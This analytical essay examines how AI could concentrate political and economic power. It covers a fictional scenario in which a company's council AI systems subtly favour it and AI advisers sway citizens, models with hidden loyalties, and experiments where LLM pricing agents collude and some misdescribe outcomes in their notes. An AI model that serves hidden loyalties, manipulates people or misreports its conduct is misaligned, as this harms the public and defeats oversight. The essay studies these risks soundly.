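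Hadshar expects AI to strengthen the loop by making it easier to turn money into work. Human workers have particular skills and become harder to organise as a firm grows. An owner could copy AI workers as fast as he could buy computing power, though she accepts that chip shortages might slow him down. This is a reason to expect g to rise, but nobody has measured g, so it doesn't show that g would pass 1.

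Several parts of the loop could work without anyone intending them to. Events might move too fast for people to follow. AI advisers might favour the company that built them because it trained them to, or because nobody thought about how their training would skew them. A company might keep its work secret because its leaders want power, or because publishing it would reveal sensitive information. Only a campaign to manipulate voters or legislators has to be deliberate.

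Gaining control through economic growth may also require a deliberate plan in the later stages. 80,000 Hours notes that to outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first need more than half of world output, and would then have to give up profitable trade and stop its technology from spreading. A company might reach a very large share without planning to, but it would be very unlikely to take those later steps by accident.

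### Project Fortress

80,000 Hours' article includes a longer fictional scenario containing the council on which a company called Apex wins three of nine seats. In the scenario, the government calls the programme Project Fortress. The right-hand column of the table shows which steps somebody planned.

| Date | What happens | Did anyone plan it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and rivals follow within months | Apex wanted the breakthrough, but not necessarily political power |
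| After the breakthrough | The US government puts all American AI development under the council | Yes, to stay ahead of China |
| After the breakthrough | Apex uses its lead to win three seats and supply the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers | Yes, as a bid for influence by one company |
| By 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment rises | No |
| By 2032 | The council's AI systems subtly favour Apex | Unclear |
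| By 2035 | Executives of Apex and a second company, Paradox, control what other council members learn | Increasingly, yes |

The turning point is a proposed merger between Apex and Paradox, which would give them 60% of the computing power that trains and runs American AI. The president proposes to block the deal. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that China will overtake the United States and that the economy will collapse. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which are older Apex or Paradox models, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal quietly fails.

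By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives could now seize the council outright, but they never do, because their systems already steer every major decision their way.

This sequence could happen without the executives agreeing in 2029 that they would rule in 2035. If somebody at Apex trained its early systems to favour the company, a plan existed from near the start, but if the bias arose by accident and the executives later noticed how useful it was, the plan came afterwards. People outside the company would have seen the same events in either case.

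Hadshar presents the scenario as a stylised illustration, and it depends on Apex's opponents being unusually helpless. Apex holds only a third of the seats. Other members would lose badly from the merger, and some of them run AI companies that could build a second economic model. The president could also ask an allied country for a forecast. The scenario works only if Apex's lead is so large that neither the second model nor the allied forecast would reveal the bias, or if fear of China makes everyone unwilling to look for it.

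### Why a seizure might come late

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that power grabs might often happen at the end of a "long, messy process". By then the world could look so different that today's ideas for protecting the US government against a coup would be irrelevant. The group taking power might be a new organisation of humans and AI systems that no current law describes. But her article also allows for a seizure that comes first, since someone who took control of the United States or China while that country led in AI might go on to dominate the world.

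The messy period would make a later seizure easier partly because few people would recognise the danger. Hadshar doubts that even wealthy insiders could easily tell ordinary corruption and business deals from a change that would permanently cost them their influence. They would also have wars and unemployment to worry about. Some who understood might still not resist, because automation could make anyone with capital so rich that they would accept losing their political power.

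Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers power grabs more central than she does, and she gives more weight to wealth and public understanding, though neither dismisses the other's concerns. Much of their disagreement may depend on how fast AI improves. If one developer's AI improved enormously within months, that developer could take over before slower changes in wealth or public opinion had much effect. If progress took decades, those changes would have time to determine who was in a position to take over. But Hadshar points out that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal without any sudden leap in technology, so coups would be a risk even if progress were slow.

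Hadshar wants researchers to consider both deliberate action and structural forces. When her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether cases with a deliberate adversary were more worrying, she agreed, and said we will probably end up in a world where powerful people are trying hard to concentrate power. She noted that companies already race to build general AI first and that the United States openly pursues dominance in AI. These are examples of rivals, and her prediction is that powerful people will be ambitious, not that they will work together.

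Her claim about the order of events would look mistaken if someone used AI to seize a country while wealth was still widely spread and the public well informed. It would also look mistaken if power became extremely concentrated and stayed that way for decades without anyone in the elite ever trying to secure it.

### How drift could supply the planners

An unplanned process can also change who reaches the top. Suppose that one in twenty people starting out in AI companies and government wants power above almost everything else, and that these people are twice as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion. After four promotions they would hold about 46% of the posts, and after five about 63%. This could happen without anyone favouring them on purpose, since they may work longer hours or be more willing to push a rival aside.

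The result depends heavily on the factor of two, which is an invented number. Colleagues often distrust obvious ambition, and a board that halved ambitious people's chances at one promotion would cancel the doubling at another. 80,000 Hours also considers a more hopeful kind of selection, in which the leaders are unusually competent and took power reluctantly because they thought a race to build unsafe AI was worse. It calls this possible but unlikely.

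A seizure selects more strongly than a career does for people willing to take power. If ten people could take control and nine declined, the one who didn't would rule. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if wanting power tends to go with a lack of empathy or with sadism, a world with many power grabs would have worse rulers than one without them.

Holding power can also change what people want. A company head who never wanted to govern may find, after ten years of unplanned growth, that ministers depend on him and that whoever wins the next election could break up his company. He may then want to keep control because he is afraid of losing what he has built.

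### The closing of Venice's Great Council

In medieval Venice, fortunes grew without any plan, and the rich then deliberately shut others out of power. Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014) that long-distance trade first spread political power in the city and later helped to concentrate it.

Venice's trade with Constantinople and the eastern Mediterranean grew quickly in the late tenth century, and many merchants became rich enough to demand recognition. Endorsing a document of the doge, the city's ruler, showed that a man had gained social standing. Sixty-five people endorsed one in 960, and 128 did in 982. In 1032 the merchants used their new strength to stop doges from passing the office down within a family, and in 1172 they used it to set up a parliament. A new kind of contract, the *colleganza*, let investors finance a voyage and share the profit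 with the merchant who sailed. Even people without capital or collateral could take part, and many poor Venetians became rich while some rich ones became poor.

The same trade made a small group of families extremely wealthy, but their position was not secure. Puga and Trefler use the names of 8,178 men elected to the parliament, the Great Council, between 1261 and 1296 to show that the most powerful families were losing seats to newcomers.

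In 1297 the richest families began to shut others out. By the end of the *Serrata*, or closure, in 1323, only a hereditary nobility could sit in the Great Council. Puga and Trefler argue that the richest avoided a revolt by first letting newly rich families in. The enlarged group then reserved the best long-distance trade for itself, and by the early 1330s poorer families could no longer join. Families that had dominated the council before 1297 continued to dominate the most lucrative trade, carried by state-sponsored galley convoys, long afterwards. Records of 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 show that they kept their hold on it partly by marrying one another.

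Puga and Trefler call the winners a "tightly knit cabal". They certainly coordinated, since a council can't pass laws without agreement, but hereditary membership wasn't secret. It also wasn't a power grab in the usual sense, because the families changed the rules as members of the body that made them. An AI elite might do the same through a licensing law that admitted only existing developers.

The records support the claim about motive well, because the leading families were losing ground just before they acted. The claim that they bought off the newcomers to prevent a revolt rests more on an economic model that fits the order of events. Growing trade doesn't always end this way. Puga and Trefler cite research by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who found that Atlantic trade strengthened merchants against the crown in countries that had already limited their monarchs' power,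 such as England.

The parallel with AI fails in at least two important ways. Venice's richest families had to share power with a whole nobility because excluded merchants could revolt. Rulers with automated armies and workforces might have no such reason to share, so an AI elite could be far smaller. Venetian merchants also sat in the parliament they closed, whereas AI executives would need a government to pass the law for them, and its members could refuse. Venice changed more slowly too, with more than three centuries between the revival of trade and the closure. But slow change did not protect the Venetians, who had built some of the most open institutions in Europe before the richest families closed them.

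### What 272 experts were asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. The 272 experts considered 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 80 people rated power centralisation.

| Question about power centralisation | Answer |
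|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47, fourth of the 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | 18% (95% interval: 12% to 25%) |
| The same, if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Share of all experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second to weapons and cyberattacks |

The 18% covers financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as permanent authoritarian rule, because the study counted both as catastrophic. An expert could therefore have had in mind a monopoly that caused large financial losses rather than rule by a handful of people. The study also warns that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do, and that its experts disagreed especially widely about risks with no historical record, including this one.

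*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described the risk without distinguishing planned from unplanned causes, so an expert who feared a coup could have given the same answer as one who feared market forces. In their written reasons, experts tended to cite structural causes, such as economies of scale in computing power, self-reinforcing advantages, and a feedback between commercial and political power that resembles Hadshar's loop.

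The category came from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier publications. The database did record intent, classing 35% of descriptions of power centralisation as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as neither or unclear. These figures count published descriptions, so they can't show which cause is more likely. "Intentional" would also cover rivals with no shared plan.

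## How to tell agreement from parallel self-interest

To an outsider, the five people who make the important decisions in 2040 could look the same whether or not they had agreed on anything in 2030. Either way, all five would have gained power and would probably oppose laws that threatened it. Philosophers have argued about who bears the burden of proof in such cases. Economists and courts deal with a narrower version of the problem when they try to determine whether several companies charging the same high price agreed to do so.

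### What each side has to prove

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that you explain a social event by finding the people who wanted and planned it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, since few things turn out exactly as intended. A man who wants to buy a house, for example, doesn't want prices to rise, but he pushes them up slightly by entering the market. Popper thought social science should explain unforeseen results like this one.

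Charles Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replied that Popper had refuted a theory nobody holds. Hardly anyone believes that plotters cause everything or always get what they want. Failed plots also change history. The Soviet officials who attempted a coup in August 1991 were trying to preserve the old order, but their failure led to the end of the Soviet state. Other plots succeed, as in 1688, when a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to England, James II's leading officers arranged in advance to desert him, and William took the throne. Pigden added that every coup needs a conspiracy and that enough coups succeed to make conspiracy an important factor in history. AI could weaken that argument, since a ruler with an army of loyal machines might not need fellow plotters.

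Pigden's main example is George II, who put off announcing his prime minister when he became king. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by increasing the Civil List, the income that Parliament granted him. The queen or another adviser may have planned the delay to get him the money. The king may have been undecided until somebody noticed that indecision could get him more money and advised him to prolong it. Or he may just have been slow and lucky. Parliament would have voted him the money in all three cases, so a historian would need evidence from inside the palace, such as a letter between the king and queen, to tell them apart. Pigden argues that nobody should presume against the plot before looking for that evidence.

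Some critics think Pigden misread Popper. On their reading, Popper was objecting to a social science that looks only for people's intentions, and never said it was naive to suspect a particular plot. If they are right, the two philosophers hardly disagree. Someone who claims that a cabal produced the elite of 2040 has to show both that its members agreed and that their agreement produced the elite, since they may have been aiming at something else. Calling the claim a conspiracy theory is not a good enough reason to reject it.

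Structural explanations also need evidence. In the 1980s the social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists for relying on functional explanations, which explain something by its useful effects. An example would be the claim that governments regulate AI lightly because light regulation benefits the companies that own it. Even if the companies do benefit, they do so after legislators have voted, so something has to connect the benefit to the votes. As The New York Review of Books summarised his objection, Marx's historical claims explain nothing until somebody shows how individuals' choices bring the outcome about. Showing that an elite benefited is therefore not enough. Lindblom's example of a minister who drops a levy because she expects investors to leave would meet Elster's demand, because it links the outcome to her choice.

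The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) was one of the works Elster criticized, replied that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. Even before Darwin explained how usefulness could lengthen a neck, naturalists could have had good reason to think that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed. They would have needed to find that such features tend to appear where they would be useful. Suppose that 18 of 20 countries with large AI companies regulated AI lightly, compared with 5 of 20 countries without any. On Cohen's view, that would be some evidence that the laws are light because light laws benefit the companies. Elster could answer that a general dislike of regulation might have both attracted the companies and produced the laws.

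Cohen seems right that people can know that a benefit helps explain an outcome before they know how. But this doesn't help much in deciding whether there was a conspiracy, because the same five people benefit in all three histories, which differ over how that benefit led to the outcome. Cohen also accepted that a benefit can have its effect through someone who notices it and acts on it, so even a successful functional explanation wouldn't rule out a conspiracy.

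### How rivals can keep prices high without a promise

Economists have a standard model of rivals who act as one without agreeing to. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, which maximizes their total profit M, each earns M/n per period. A firm that charges a cent less wins every customer and earns almost M, but the others notice, and from the next period onwards everyone sells at cost and earns nothing, a threat economists call a grim trigger.

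Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next period's profit. If a firm values it at 90 cents, δ is 0.9. Keeping to the high price forever is worth

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n)/(1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth M once. The firm therefore keeps to the high price if (M/n)/(1 − δ) is at least M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

δ must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five, and 0.9 with ten. Each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows, so it gains more by taking the others' customers and has to care more about the future to resist.

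The firms in this model coordinate tacitly, without promising anything. The result counts as emergent, even though customers pay the same price a cartel would charge.

The formula shows that a high price can last, not that firms will reach it. Selling at cost is also stable, because a firm that raises its price alone loses all its customers. Firms can settle on a price in one meeting if they talk to each other, but otherwise they need another way to reach one, such as following the largest seller.

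They also have to notice cheating quickly. If the others take k periods to find out, the cheat earns M in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Suppose five firms have a δ of 0.95 per month. They can hold the price if they detect cheating within four months, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. If detection takes five months, the figure falls to 0.77 and they can't.

### From prices to power

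The same reasoning applies whenever rivals do better by holding back together. If each gets C while they hold back, D in the period when it breaks ranks, and P in every period after that, holding back can last if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The two AI developers each got 6 if both slowed down, 8 from building alone and 4 if both built, so their threshold is (8 − 6)/(8 − 4), or 0.5. Developers who would certainly race if they faced the choice once could therefore both hold back if they expected to face it repeatedly. Two ambitious rivals might similarly leave each other's territory alone, with one avoiding the other's generals and the other avoiding the first one's chip suppliers.

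Several conditions common in markets may not hold in a struggle for power. For example, prices are usually public, so a firm soon finds out when a rival undercuts it. A secret training run or a private meeting with a general is much harder to detect.

The injured party must also be able to retaliate. A firm that loses its customers today can cut its own price tomorrow, but a rival that has lost control of the army may never be able to respond. If a developer that broke ranks stayed ahead forever, it would earn 8 in every period instead of once. Since 8/(1 − δ) is always more than 6/(1 − δ), it would break ranks however patient it was. Less drastic risks also make restraint harder to sustain. If δ is 0.95 but there is a 20% chance each period that something such as nationalisation ends the contest and its profits for everyone, the effective δ is only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is just enough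 for four firms to hold the monopoly price, but not for five.

Rivals who can't talk also need an obvious outcome to settle on. A price is one number that everyone can copy. There is no equally obvious way to divide a country among five people, with one taking the chips, another the defence ministry and a third influence over the president. They could still end up with such a division after years of fighting that none of them could win. But if each left the others' areas alone from the start, that would be much better evidence of an agreement than a shared price is.

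People who share an interest can act alike without coordinating, as when two shopkeepers both vote for lower business taxes. If five AI companies all lobby against a tax, their identical positions are very weak evidence that they have talked, or even that they are watching one another.

### What pricing software does without instructions

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* in which two firms left their pricing to simple Q-learning programs, which try different actions and keep a running score of the results of each. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price.

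Shops are unlikely to use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of both firms in a market copied from Calvano's. Each unit of the product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each model received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Both models had instructions to maximise long-run profit.

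Fish and her colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In one, they told the model not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits under the first version came close to a monopolist's, while prices under the second averaged about 1.69, roughly halfway between competition and monopoly. A shop owner could easily have written either version without thinking about collusion.

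To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, but fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting instead. These changes are small, but they show that the written plans affected the prices. When the team repeated the basic experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was 1.79.

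Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily collusion between AI agents breaks down, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "impatient" agents to maximise it over a short one. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, two impatient agents charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more. When one of two patient agents had less access to its competitor's past prices, the pair charged only 7% more. Patience and access to past prices therefore mattered as the theory predicts. The number of sellers also mattered, but its effect fit the theory less closely.

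| Patient sellers | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price, for identical products | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

But four sellers can sometimes capture most of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured the share captured in four-firm markets run with small, cheap models from four companies. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79% and four of Google's Gemini 72%, while four of DeepSeek's model captured only 24%. Four of OpenAI's drifted to prices so high that on average the firms earned less than they would have by competing. One model of each kind captured 2%, but two Claudes and two Geminis captured 92%. Using different suppliers therefore does not guarantee competition.

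Four sellers could manage this partly because their products differed slightly, so undercutting didn't win every customer. In Lee's market each firm earns about 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition, and a firm that undercuts the others can earn at most about 0.36. With these profits, the general formula gives a threshold of about 0.56 instead of 0.75.

The threat of punishment doesn't fully explain these results, though. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agents seem to have stopped adjusting their prices. Lee cites other researchers who showed that high prices between simpler learning programs can come from too little experimentation, without any strategy.

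The agents' own accounts were no better as evidence. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm kept its opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near competitive prices after a series of one-cent cuts, but those agents called the result tacit collusion, so anyone who read only their notes would have wrongly concluded that the firms were colluding.

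There is also evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

These experiments make a high shared price weaker evidence of an agreement, since machines can arrive at such a price without agreeing to it. They are less informative about contests for power, because the agents could usually see one another's prices, played hundreds of rounds, and could not drive a rival out for good. These conditions are the most likely to be missing when people compete to control a state.

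### Where American antitrust law draws the line

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company breaks this rule by agreeing with its competitors to raise prices, but not by raising its own price because it expects them to follow. American courts have therefore spent decades trying to tell the two apart.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema outside central Baltimore had asked the big film distributors for new releases, and all of them had refused. Each had its own reason, because the large downtown cinemas sold more tickets. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand, holding that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement.

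*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same idea to the start of a lawsuit. Customers claimed that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted the head of one company, who had said competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the complaint gave no time, place or person for the supposed agreement, and because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs now have to offer facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal documents, which are often the only place the proof could be.

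Courts look for "plus factors", facts beyond parallel conduct that suggest an agreement. The usual ones are a motive to conspire, actions that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, and signs of communication, such as secret meetings or exchanges of private data.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the extra facts matter so much. Suppose one in ten groups of competitors has a secret agreement. All of those groups raise their prices together, but so do 60% of the others, because their costs go up or they follow a leader. A joint rise then increases the probability of an agreement from 10% to only about 16%. Now suppose the executives also met secretly just before the rise, which happens in half of the groups with an agreement and 2% of the rest. The probability rises to about 82%.

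Some plus factors are more useful than others. In *In re Flat Glass* (2004), a federal appeals court noted that the first two largely restate the fact that firms in a concentrated industry depend on one another. Every firm in the pricing game has a motive to keep prices high and would lose by doing so alone. The court gave more weight to evidence that companies had communicated. Motive is also weak evidence of agreement among a political elite, whose members would all have a motive to limit elections and courts whether or not they had discussed it.

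People can also communicate through a third party. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate. Landlords who never speak to each other might still give private figures to the same company. If ministries, armies and AI companies all took advice from one supplier's system, investigators would similarly have to look at what information the system held about each of them and what it passed on.

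Pricing software that reaches high prices by itself is harder for the law to deal with, because no human intended to collude. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a language model whether it would collude, which it firmly denies. Several merchants could use such models in good faith, and their customers would still overpay. AI systems advising rival politicians or executives might likewise steer these people into cooperating without knowing it. By the definition used for a coordinated group, that would not be a conspiracy among the people, but it could become one if they noticed the pattern and agreed to keep it.

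### The no-poaching e-mails

A case from Silicon Valley is an example of better evidence. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. It alleged that pairs of these companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees about jobs they hadn't applied for. Cold calls are one of the main ways engineers learn that a competitor would pay more. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Employees then sued, and in 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel.

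An outsider could not tell from the conduct alone whether the companies had an agreement. Apple might have avoided calling Google's engineers because it expected Google to call Apple's if it did. By the logic of the pricing game, two companies that expect to compete for decades could maintain such restraint without communicating.

But the companies did communicate. In 2005 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told colleagues about an angry call from Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, who had warned that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". That alone was only a threat, and a rival can respond to a threat without promising anything. Other messages were stronger evidence of an agreement. Google kept a list of companies that its recruiters were not to call. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt,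 and Google told Apple that it would dismiss the recruiter within the hour. Schmidt had earlier asked for information about the list to be given to a competitor verbally, because he didn't want to leave a paper trail that could lead to a lawsuit.

No jury reached a verdict, but these e-mails are hard to explain innocently. One side asked for a commitment, the other gave it, and both treated a breach as something to apologise for and correct. The head of Palm, another phone maker, received a similar proposal from Jobs in 2007 and refused, replying that it was probably illegal. His refusal shows that a company in the same industry could decline.

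Apple and Google were becoming fierce competitors in smartphones during the same years. Even bitter rivals can secretly agree on one subject, so public quarrels between AI companies wouldn't prove that their leaders agree on nothing. The executives were only trying to keep their engineers, so they were not a coordinated group of the kind in the first history.

Almost none of this was visible until investigators and courts obtained the companies' records. If nobody has the authority to demand such records, a lack of incriminating e-mails is only weak evidence that there was no agreement. It is stronger evidence after a thorough search, and stronger still if the supposed plot would have required many people to exchange messages over many years.

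### Signs of each history

An investigator in 2040 who had access to the five people's records, and to the AI systems they used, could look for the following.

- **A coordinated group:** The records contain assurances that the five gave one another, directly or through a go-between, and complaints when somebody broke them. At least one of them gave up an advantage that he could safely have kept, and the others later repaid him. Tests of the AI systems find hidden loyalties that serve several of the five at once.
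- **Uncoordinated ambition:** Private plans describe how to gain control of the state, but at the expense of the other four. Each spends heavily on protection against the rest. Truces between them are short and end when one of them thinks he can win.
- **By-product concentration:** The important decisions have ordinary reasons behind them, such as costs, contracts and polls, and the people who made them rarely discussed political control. Companies and ministries that changed their leaders went on making the same choices. Countries with very different leaders but similar markets ended up with similar elites.

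## Whether a planning group could keep its secret and its members

In the first of the three histories, five people agreed on a plan in 2030 and kept to it for ten years. At any point, someone could have exposed them or one of the five could have betrayed the others. AI would change the likelihood of both, sometimes to the plotters' disadvantage.

### The chance that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long a secret can last. Suppose N people know it, and each has a small chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year. If N stays constant, the chance that the secret is out after t years is then

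1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: PRISM, the programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of worthless forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff and six years of secrecy, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure, but the FBI case gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest estimate to be generous to conspirators.

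| People who know | Chance of exposure within 20 years, if p is 4.09 in a million | The same, if p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 55% | Almost 100% |

The formula caps the average number of leaks at one a year, however many people are involved. This is odd for very large groups, but it makes almost no difference to the figures in the table.

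The original paper contained a more serious mistake. Grimes also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, and concluded that the chance of exposure would eventually fall. This is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the changing leak rate over time, so the chance of exposure can only rise. The results for groups of constant size still hold.

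With either value of p, five people who told nobody else would probably keep their secret. But the heads of two AI companies can't train a model with hidden loyalties by themselves today. They would need engineers to build it and probably others to keep testers away, so the row for 100 people is a better guide to such a plot.

The absence of a leak is reasonable evidence against a huge plot but very weak evidence against a tiny one. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a plot exists, and twenty years pass without a leak. If the plot would have needed 10,000 people, your estimate should fall to about 5%, using the lower value of p. If it would have needed only five, your estimate should barely change.

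### Why the true odds are hard to know

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that Grimes's figures can't support general conclusions about conspiracies. All three secrets came out, and nobody knows how many others never did, so p may be too high. Grimes acknowledges this possibility, but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. He counted whole workforces as being in on the secret, although few NSA employees can have known the details of PRISM. If only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher. These errors bias p in opposite directions and nobody can measure either, so the true figure could lie well outside the range in the table.

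None of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Edward Snowden was a contractor who discovered what the NSA was doing. Peter Buxtun worked for the health service that ran the Tuskegee study, and Frederic Whitehurst worked in the FBI's laboratory. So the chance of exposure may depend on how many people are in a position to notice a plot, and they can far outnumber the plotters.

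A leak may also achieve nothing. Grimes assumes that any leak ends the conspiracy, but Hagen points out that others had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little came of it. Disclosures by two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also had little effect. Snowden had documents to support his claims. If people believe only one leak in ten, the 55% in the table falls to about 8%.

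People also don't decide independently whether to talk. One person's confession may encourage others, and a frightening punishment may silence everybody. If each of 100 people has a separate 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If they would all talk in the same circumstances, and those circumstances have a 1% chance of arising, the chance is only 1%. Real groups are somewhere in between. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still assumes that leaks are independent.

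Plotters may need secrecy only until they have what they want. Around 60 BC, Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus secretly agreed to support one another in Roman politics. The agreement became public within about a year, but by then the three were too strong for their opponents to stop. Their alliance ended from within. Crassus died on campaign in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey went to war with each other.

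### How long partners stay together

Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would gain a lot and lose little by leaving it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses his idea to argue that we have grounds to doubt a defectible conspiracy exists if it is supposed to have lasted a long time without any defections. Price-fixing cartels are a useful test of how partners behave, because their members are selfish, often break the law together and could each gain by cheating.

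*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of legal and illegal cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but some lasted for decades. Between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten years, depending on the sample, so an agreement that held from 2030 to 2040 would be unusual but not extraordinary. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found that 120 cartels punished by Brazil's competition authority lasted four years on average, and about a fifth of them lasted less than three months.

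These samples have the same weakness as Grimes's. Cartels that nobody caught may have lasted longer, and those that failed within weeks may have left no record.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Almost 80% ended when competition authorities intervened, in some cases after a member had decided to confess. American law offers automatic amnesty to the first member that comes forward before an investigation begins. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, told the authorities about its cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel was no longer having much effect on prices because a large producer had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc kept quiet about its cartel in methylglucamine, whose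 two members controlled the whole world market.

Levenstein and Suslow attribute only six of the 81 break-ups mainly to cheating. New competitors can be just as destructive. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members soon gave up. A group that controlled the best AI would face the same danger if an outside developer caught up.

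In the repeated pricing game, the threat of retaliation keeps firms colluding. But among the 81 cartels, those that retaliated were more likely to collapse, perhaps because they were already in trouble. Cartels that compensated members who sold less than their agreed share were more likely to survive. Members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. A president with one year left in office might be a similarly unreliable partner.

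A cartel member can report the cartel to the authorities, but plotters who had taken over a state would be the authorities. Anyone who wanted to leave would have nobody to protect him, which removes one kind of betrayal and makes violence more likely. Svolik (2012) argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators have to deal with both the masses and the elites they rule with. In his data, roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those, or nearly half of all the dictators.

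Some elites do share power for a long time, but their rules last only while somebody can enforce them against the most powerful member. When Svolik's book came out, China was a dictatorship that changed its leaders regularly and by rule. In 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping later took a third term.

### Fewer people who could notice

AI could help plotters most clearly by reducing the number of witnesses. Suppose 200 people at an AI company could notice that someone is building a hidden loyalty into a model, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it before release. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87%. If AI systems take over most of the work and only five such people remain, the chance falls to about 5%. It may be even lower, because the leaders choose which five to keep.

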